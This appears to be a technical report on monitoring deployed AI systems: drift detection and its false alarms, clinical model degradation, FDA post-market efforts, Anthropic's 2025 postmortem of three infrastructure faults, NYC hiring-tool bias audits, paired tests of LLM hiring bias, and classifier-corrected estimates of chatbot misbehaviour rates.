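A significance test measures whether a change is real, not whether it is large enough to matter. With a million messages in each period, the KS test flags a gap of just 0.2 percentage points, and almost any two years will differ by that much.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. A hospital model described below uses 91 inputs. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms per check on average, even if nothing had changed. If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps false alarms rare but makes each test less sensitive. Another option is to test the model's outputs, which are far fewer.

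A fixed threshold such as 0.1 for the PSI has the opposite fault, because it doesn't adjust for sample size. With ten bins and only 200 messages in each period, an unchanged system would have an average PSI of about 0.09 and would exceed the threshold roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 messages in each period, the four-band example's PSI of 0.098 would be far beyond chance but still wouldn't trigger an alert. The 0.1 threshold is a convention and isn't based on how much harm a given shift does to patients or customers.

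Some recent research instead defines false alarms by harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points for 1,280 cases. An alert on any other shift counts as false, even if the shift is real. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average loss over time and raises an alert when the loss exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance. This method is closer to what a safety indicator should be, since the tolerance can be based on a safety claim. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and estimating the loss requires at least some ground truth.

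### How to judge a flag

An operator can measure a drift flag's false-alarm rate before relying on it, for example by repeatedly splitting one month's messages at random into two halves and running the test on them. The halves differ only by chance, so every alert is false. To measure the detection delay, the operator can introduce a shift into stored data and count the days from the shift to the alert.

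*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares detectors on shifts of several sizes. The PSI detected the smallest shift 40% of the time, took about 5 days, and averaged 1.6 false alarms. The KS test detected it 30% of the time and took about 7 days, but averaged only 0.2 false alarms. For the largest shift, the KS test reached a 90% detection rate in 2 days. Standard MMD detected none of the shifts, although the Toronto researchers discussed below found that MMD applied to a model's outputs was the best choice for their data. Detector rankings evidently don't carry over from one dataset to another, so an operator has to run this kind of trial on its own data.

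Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful drift is rare. Suppose the clinic tests once a day and harmful drift occurs twice a year. A false-alarm rate of 5% per test will produce about 18 false alarms a year, and only one alert in ten will be real. At a rate of 1%, about one alert in three will be real. But the detector then needs more evidence before it raises an alert, and each day of delay exposes about 2,700 more messages to the fault.

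The clinic should also log what happened after each alert. If 20 alerts led to three repairs, the share that led to action is 15%, and staff may soon stop reading the alerts. A low share can also mean that nobody looked, so the log should separate "investigated and harmless" from "not investigated". An operator could raise the share to 100% by setting the threshold so high that only severe drift triggers an alert, so the clinic should also record every drift problem that staff or users found before any alert.

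A drift flag shouldn't trigger retraining automatically. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested ADWIN and two other detectors in setups where each alarm reset the model. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 100 cases of a real change. In nearly every setup, many false alarms made the model worse because each reset discarded what it had learned, and the damage was greater where the real drift was mild. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review for hospital laboratories, recommends retraining only after someone has found the cause of the drift. It also discusses an earlier study in which performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. These combinations came from several fields, and the review cautions that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

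### Do flags track real loss of performance?

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on real hospital data. It used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model looked for 14 kinds of finding in each image. The researchers tracked its performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To detect drift, they ran MMD on a combination of condensed images and model outputs. The drift detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the AUROC hardly moved.

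*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text hosted on an EU site, cites this as a case where tracking accuracy failed and a drift detector succeeded, which gives the detector too much credit. If performance really was stable, the detector correctly flagged a change in the patients, but the flag was a false alarm about the model. But COVID-19, which was filling the hospital, wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC couldn't measure whether the model was any use for it. The evidence supports the modest claim by Kore and colleagues that a flag is a reason to test the model again.

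Their strongest practical argument is that a hospital can use an input flag to learn when its audit sample needs to change. Suppose a hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients are 90% male, and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the patients become 90% female and the rate for each sex stays the same, the true figure rises to about 19%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women will still show 9%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its own counts.)

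Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 raised a flag, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. They couldn't explain the difference, but it means a change affecting mainly older patients could go unflagged for longer. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

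In a later study, drift flags coincided with drops in model performance more often. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that used 91 inputs to predict death in hospital within two weeks. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the detector flagged both changes, and the model got worse for some patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 for people with respiratory diseases. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, the detector did not flag the change. It may have missed a real shift, or the switch may not have affected the predictions.

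Detecting the COVID-19 shift depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Subasri and colleagues also found that updating the model after a flag worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or not at all. They reported an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. This is hard to believe because the maximum AUROC is 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size needs checking. The study was also a simulation on past records, so no doctor acted on a flag.

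*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, usually worsened first. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For a system that predicted which patients would need intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that, while the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed little change in the first six months, although the predicted risks used to decide which patients to escalate were already inaccurate.

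Kopanitsa then tested which signals were associated with the loss of calibration. Missing inputs had the most consistent association, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 in the four systems. Late data was also associated with the loss in three systems. Changes in patient demographics, which many drift monitors track, had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, none distinguishable from zero. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes, so the loss of calibration came more from changes in how staff worked and recorded data than from changes in the patient population.

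These are associations across about two dozen months per system, and two things that both worsen over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. Still, counting blank fields is about the cheapest form of monitoring and gives results immediately, whereas the true outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to arrive. On this evidence, a hospital should set up flags for missing and late data before it buys anything more elaborate.

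*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* found closer agreement between drift flags and performance for a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its KS test flagged changes in equipment manufacturer, patient age and hospital department, and performance fell in each case. The researchers had arranged for these changes to be abrupt, which made them easier to detect than a gradual change in how nurses fill in forms.

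### The FDA's request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, with answers due by December 1, 2025. It asked which metrics they use, where their data comes from, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA observed that evaluations of many such devices rely mainly on retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment. It used "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, which shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. The request was for discussion only and set no policy.

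In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after sale among other topics (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices, and that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards. Public results are therefore unlikely before 2028. Health Data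 Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals to decide beforehand who may take a device offline.

### Fixed test prompts for language models

Input statistics are less useful for a general chatbot, because users' topics change with the news. Operators can instead write a fixed set of prompts whose answers a program can grade, send it to the live service every day, and track the share of correct answers. Because the prompts never change, a lasting drop in that share must come from the system. This method works even when the provider updates a model without telling anyone.

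Chance still affects the daily score, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With 500 prompts and a usual score of 90%, the score will often move by a point or two from one day to the next. The prompts can also leak into training data, and the model may then pass them without being any better at similar questions. The prompts cover only what somebody thought to ask. Sampling live conversations covers more, but it takes more labour and intrudes more on users' privacy.

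### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains. None of the faults was a deliberate change to a model.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 to 16, later on Amazon's platform |
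| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Word selection | August 25 or 26 | A compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the likeliest next word or word fragment | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server as the first.

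The compiler bug had been there for months, but a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide it. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or vanished depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. The company says its own evaluations missed the decline because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. It adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't reported, and that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints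 jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Monitoring inputs would not have helped, since users were asking the same things as before. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and it added a test for unexpected characters. Both are sensible, but a daily run of 500 prompts would not have caught the routing fault early. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if all four answers had failed, the score would have dropped by less than a point. Anthropic would have needed roughly 14,000 answers to have a good chance of detecting such a small drop. When 16% were misrouted, about 80 prompts would have been affected, and if half of those answers had failed, the score would have dropped by about seven points, which is easy to detect.

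Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17. The postmortem it linked to described the routing fix as still being rolled out to Amazon's platform, where at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the wrong servers.

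## Bias findings: measuring unequal treatment and counting the results

A system's average performance can stay level while one group gets worse results than another. A bias finding is a documented result that a system treats groups differently in a way that may be unjustified. Some differences are justified. For example, older patients need urgent care more often than younger ones, so good triage software will rate more of their messages urgent. Whether a test produces a finding therefore depends on both the system and the measure the tester picks.

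### The main measures

Suppose the clinic's software screens 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients and flags those who should get a same-day call from a nurse.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need a call | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and need a call | 400 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
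| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4. The false negative rate is the share of people needing a call who get no flag, and the false positive rate is the share of people not needing a call who get one. Calibration by group means that a risk score has the same meaning in every group, so about 30% of people with a score of 30% need a call, whether they are old or young. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is the share of flags that are correct.

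The impact ratio makes this software look heavily biased against younger patients, while the false negative rates and the share of correct flags make it look even-handed. The choice of measure should depend on what the flag does. Here the main harm is a missed patient, so the clinic should compare false negative rates. If the flag started a fraud investigation, the main harm would fall on innocent people, so the false positive rates would matter more.

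The impact ratio needs only a record of decisions, whereas the other measures need ground truth. An employer never learns how well its rejected applicants would have done the job, which is one reason hiring audits rely on the impact ratio. Ground truth can also be biased. If staff used to dismiss one group's complaints, the clinic's records will understate how many people in that group needed a call, and software that matches those records will appear well calibrated.

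### Why the measures conflict

The clinic might want to equalise the false positive rates too. To raise the younger patients' rate to 20%, the software would have to flag 160 of them needlessly instead of 40, and only half of their flags would be right. Lowering the older patients' rate to 5% would make 94% of their flags right, against 80% for the younger patients. Either way, the flags would no longer be right equally often for both groups, because their base rates differ. Half of the older patients need a call, but only a fifth of the younger ones do.

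*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a general version for risk scores. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who need a call. Ten people with a score of 30%, for example, contribute 3 to the total, and on average 3 of them need a call. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who don't need a call, and *y* the average score of those who do. Then

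*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Equal treatment in errors requires *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, which makes the left side the same too. But the right side differs whenever the base rates do, so the equation can't hold for both groups unless prediction is perfect, with *x* at 0 and *y* at 1.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If *v* is the share of flags that are right,

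false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

With *v* at 80% and the false negative rate at 20%, this gives 20% for older patients and 5% for younger patients, as in the table. An auditor who tests every measure on groups with different base rates will therefore find a gap in any imperfect system. The operator should decide before the audit which gap would count against its safety claim.

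### The four-fifths rule

An impact ratio becomes a finding only when someone sets a threshold. The best known is the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

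Suppose a hiring tool selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. The rates are 60% and 45%, the ratio is 0.75, and the tool fails. But if it treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 53% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.37, so the tool could favour either sex. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed.

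Now suppose the tool screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes. The interval is 0.81 to 0.85, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 1,000 more women. The rule therefore misses a real gap here, even though it flagged the earlier one, which may not exist.

A significance test would get both of these cases right but, as with drift flags, it would also flag trivial gaps in very large groups. An auditor should therefore report the ratio with its interval, so that readers can see how large the gap is and how certain the estimate is.

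The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, although it rejects members of the second group five times as often. With low selection rates, an employer that selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is half a percentage point.

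### Small groups, missing data and guessed ethnicity

A tool can pass for each sex and each race but still fail for a combination of the two. Suppose it selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 White men and 60 of 100 White women. Men, women, Black applicants and White applicants all have a selection rate of 50%, but Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67.

Auditors can find bias against a particular combination of sex and race only by testing each combination separately, and these smaller groups give noisier results. Two sexes and the seven race and ethnicity categories in US employment reports make 14 groups. If each has 50 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%, the observed rates will typically range from about 38% to 62%. Each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, which may be high only by chance in a small group. The lowest ratio will then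 be around 0.6, so an unbiased tool will almost always fail the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

Leaving out small groups avoids some false findings but hides real ones. New York City's law on hiring tools, described below, lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 1,000 applicants, that means groups of fewer than 20, which are too small for a useful ratio. Among 100,000 applicants, it could mean a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise ratio. A minimum number of people would be a better cut-off than a percentage.

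Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected under the New York law lacked this information for some of them. If *a* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *m* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere from

*s*/(*a* + *m*) to (*s* + *m*)/(*a* + *m*).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If 100 known members applied and the tool selected 45, while the top group's selection rate was 50%, the reported ratio is 0.9. With 50 unknown applicants, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27.

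Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they made the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which is still large.

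Some auditors would fill in missing ethnicity data by guessing from names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, for a ratio of 0.67. If the guesses put a quarter of each group in the other one, the apparent rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, just enough to pass. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to selection. If the tool's decisions depend on names, it may treat people whose names are typical of their group worst, and guesses based on names could then exaggerate the gap.

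New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not accept guessed demographics. In its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP tells those with too little data to use other employers' records or test data instead. The published audits show that both alternatives create problems.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcement on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, as well as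 the number of people whose group is unknown.

The law sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms that it requires no action if the results are bad. It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit won't reveal bias by age or disability.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Many employers interview only the highest scorers, among whom the gap can be wider. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If only the top 5% of all candidates get interviews, that includes about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, a ratio of 0.66. The tool would pass the published audit even though the employer's actual selections would fail the same test.

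In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much information the law had made public. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 candidate notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

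Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. An employer may not use a tool of this kind, may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have chosen to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

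The audits that employers did publish looked good. Across 13 different reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8. (The paper also says 96% were above 0.8, which doesn't match.) Employers probably published selectively. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because a low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

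Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2%, which is a share of ratios rather than audits. Wright and colleagues' reports had about 30 ratios each. Nine low ratios scattered at random over 13 reports would put at least one in about half of them, so both figures could describe the same set of tools.

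Some published results provide no information about the tools. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which will show no bias beyond chance however the real tool behaves. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Only 16% of reports used test data, but real records also caused problems because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Several companies appeared to have published the same results for the same vendor's tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in a company's audit came from that company.

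In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% were misrouted and never reached DCWP. DCWP found one case of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

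DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. If stricter enforcement leads companies to publish audits they had kept private, the number of published ratios below 0.8 will rise even if no tool becomes less fair.

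### What a count of findings measures

A count of bias findings depends on effort, just as the Comptroller's count of disclosure-law breaches does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that Local Law 144 largely leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who looks only at published rates will find less than one who can run the tool.

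The number of bias findings also grows with the number of groups and measures tested, because extra comparisons add false findings just as extra drift tests add false alarms. Counting any ratio below 0.9 as a finding, instead of any ratio below 0.8, would add findings without any change in the software.

A company should therefore publish several other figures with the count. Suppose a bank uses 40 automated systems and begins testing them for bias.

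| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested, out of 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Findings | 4 | 9 |
| Findings confirmed on new data | 3 | 5 |
| People affected by confirmed findings | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Confirmed findings closed after a retest | 1 | 4 |

The count has more than doubled, but confirmed findings per tested system have fallen from 0.30 to 0.17, and the number of people affected has fallen by three quarters. These declines don't prove improvement, because the bank probably tested its most worrying systems first, so the later ones would have had fewer problems anyway.

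Multiplying the gap in rates by the size of the disadvantaged group gives an estimate of the number of people affected, as with the 1,000 women above. Each finding also needs its gap and interval reported, because the count rises by one whether the gap is 1 percentage point or 20. Testing again on new data removes many chance findings, provided the bank repeats the same comparison instead of searching for another gap.

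A finding should be closed only after a retest large enough to have detected the original gap. If a tool selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women in the first test, then 10 of each in the retest, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rises from 0.75 to 1, but with so few people this is not evidence that the problem was fixed. A bank that accepted such results could close all its open findings by running smaller tests.

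### Paired tests of language models

A general-purpose language model has a selection rate only when someone gives it decisions to make. Testers can do this by asking it to assess pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name or stated group. The candidates in each pair have identical qualifications, so a gap in selection rates can't reflect a difference in merit. Testers need neither ground truth nor personal data about real applicants.

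Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real US entry-level job postings and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model acted as a hiring manager and assessed each candidate separately, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

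Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation, in a large field experiment with real employers. The unadjusted gap in that experiment was 2.1 points, about the same as the model's.

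None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four had no clear gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models with gender results also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That may be right, but the study has only one model from 2023, so it can't show that other models of that period had the same bias. It gives firmer evidence that an operator can't assume which group a model will favour, or that a different model will favour the same group.

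A small average gap can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but many of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points. Some of the changes may have been unrelated to race, since swapping one White name for another might also change an answer. Including such swaps as a control would show how much of the 15% is specific to race.

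A name hints at a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their race and gender, and a test with only a few names may measure reactions to those particular names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same race the same surname.

Changing the question can reverse the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 anonymised résumés, each in 12 versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation, with the model acting as either a recruiter or a senior HR expert. In both roles, all five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions, whereas most of the models in the other study had favoured women for interviews.

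The two studies used mostly different models, and the male and female versions of their résumés differed in more than names. The male versions contained words like "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager", and a human reader might expect those jobs to pay differently. Keita and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by giving both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of four models still estimated a higher salary for the man in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. Part of the salary gap is therefore due to gender itself and part to the wording.

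They also asked four models which group each version belonged to. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a paired test finds no gap, the tester should check that the model detected the difference between the two candidates.

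### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often report scores on standard bias tests such as BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A typical question might describe an older and a younger man in a phone shop and ask which is bad with technology. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older man is relying on a stereotype.

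A good score is weak evidence that a model treats groups equally in use. The question puts both groups side by side, which makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious, and a model can learn to answer "can't tell" when it does. A hiring tool usually has to score one applicant at a time. Two studies cited by Keita and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. One, from 2025, compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers but marked bias in advice on salary negotiations. The other found that models that pass explicit bias tests still rely on stereotypes when they compare two candidates.

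These studies show that a model can get a clean benchmark result and still treat people unequally, but not how often this happens. An operator choosing between models would need to know how closely BBQ scores correlate with gaps in real decisions across many models, which neither result shows. A bad score is still a useful warning, since a model that relies on stereotypes on questions this plain may well do so elsewhere.

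Paired tests that are too simple can mislead in the same way. Keita and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found in 2025 that short instructions against bias stopped working once the tests included realistic hiring context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

An operator should therefore run paired tests on its own system, with the prompts, documents and model version it uses, and repeat them after each update. The tests also have to be large enough to detect small gaps. If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a test of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points and will usually miss a gap of one point. At a company with 100,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, a one-point gap would mean that about 1,000 fewer of them get an interview.

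## Estimating how often a deployed chatbot or agent misbehaves

Paired tests use invented applicants, so they can't show how often a system goes wrong with real users. To find that out, operators measure a behaviour's prevalence, the share of all outputs, conversations or actions that have a given harmful property. Nobody can read every conversation with a popular chatbot, so operators estimate prevalence from a sample and usually have a second AI model read most of it.

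### From a definition to an estimate

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot, which handles a million conversations a month, encourages self-harm. The company first writes a definition with borderline examples, because "encourages" could cover anything from giving instructions to failing to mention a helpline. It then samples conversations at random, labels each one harmful or harmless, and corrects the estimated rate for labelling errors. Finally, it reports the estimate with an uncertainty interval and says which conversations the sample could have included.

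The measured rate of misbehavior can vary greatly with what counts as misbehavior. Forum AI, which tests chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and choice of sources also counted.

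The misbehavior rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per task, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one task. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a task of 300 actions has about a 3% chance of including a harmful one.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

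A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The flagged share therefore includes some harmless conversations:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

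*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders, using human-labelled cases to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of conversations, with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity. The estimated misbehavior rate is then 0.002 / 0.797, or about 0.25%, half the flagged share. A small change in specificity would change this estimate substantially.

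| Specificity | False flags per million harmless conversations | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.50% |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | 0.25% |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.5%, false flags would account for everything the classifier flagged, so the company has to know the specificity very precisely. If people check 1,000 harmless conversations and find 3 false flags, the 95% interval for that count is 0.6 to 8.8, and the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.55%. With 30 false flags in 10,000 harmless conversations, the range narrows to between 0.09% and 0.37%. Both ranges leave out uncertainty in the flagged share and the sensitivity, so the real uncertainty is larger.

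*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for error from both the sample and the classifier. The study used a classifier to find similar comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper. A program randomly redrew the sample of papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times, applied the formula each time and took the middle 95% of the results as the range for the estimate. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, meaning it wrongly flagged 3.2% of dissimilar comments, so any flagged share below 3.2% gave an estimate of zero.

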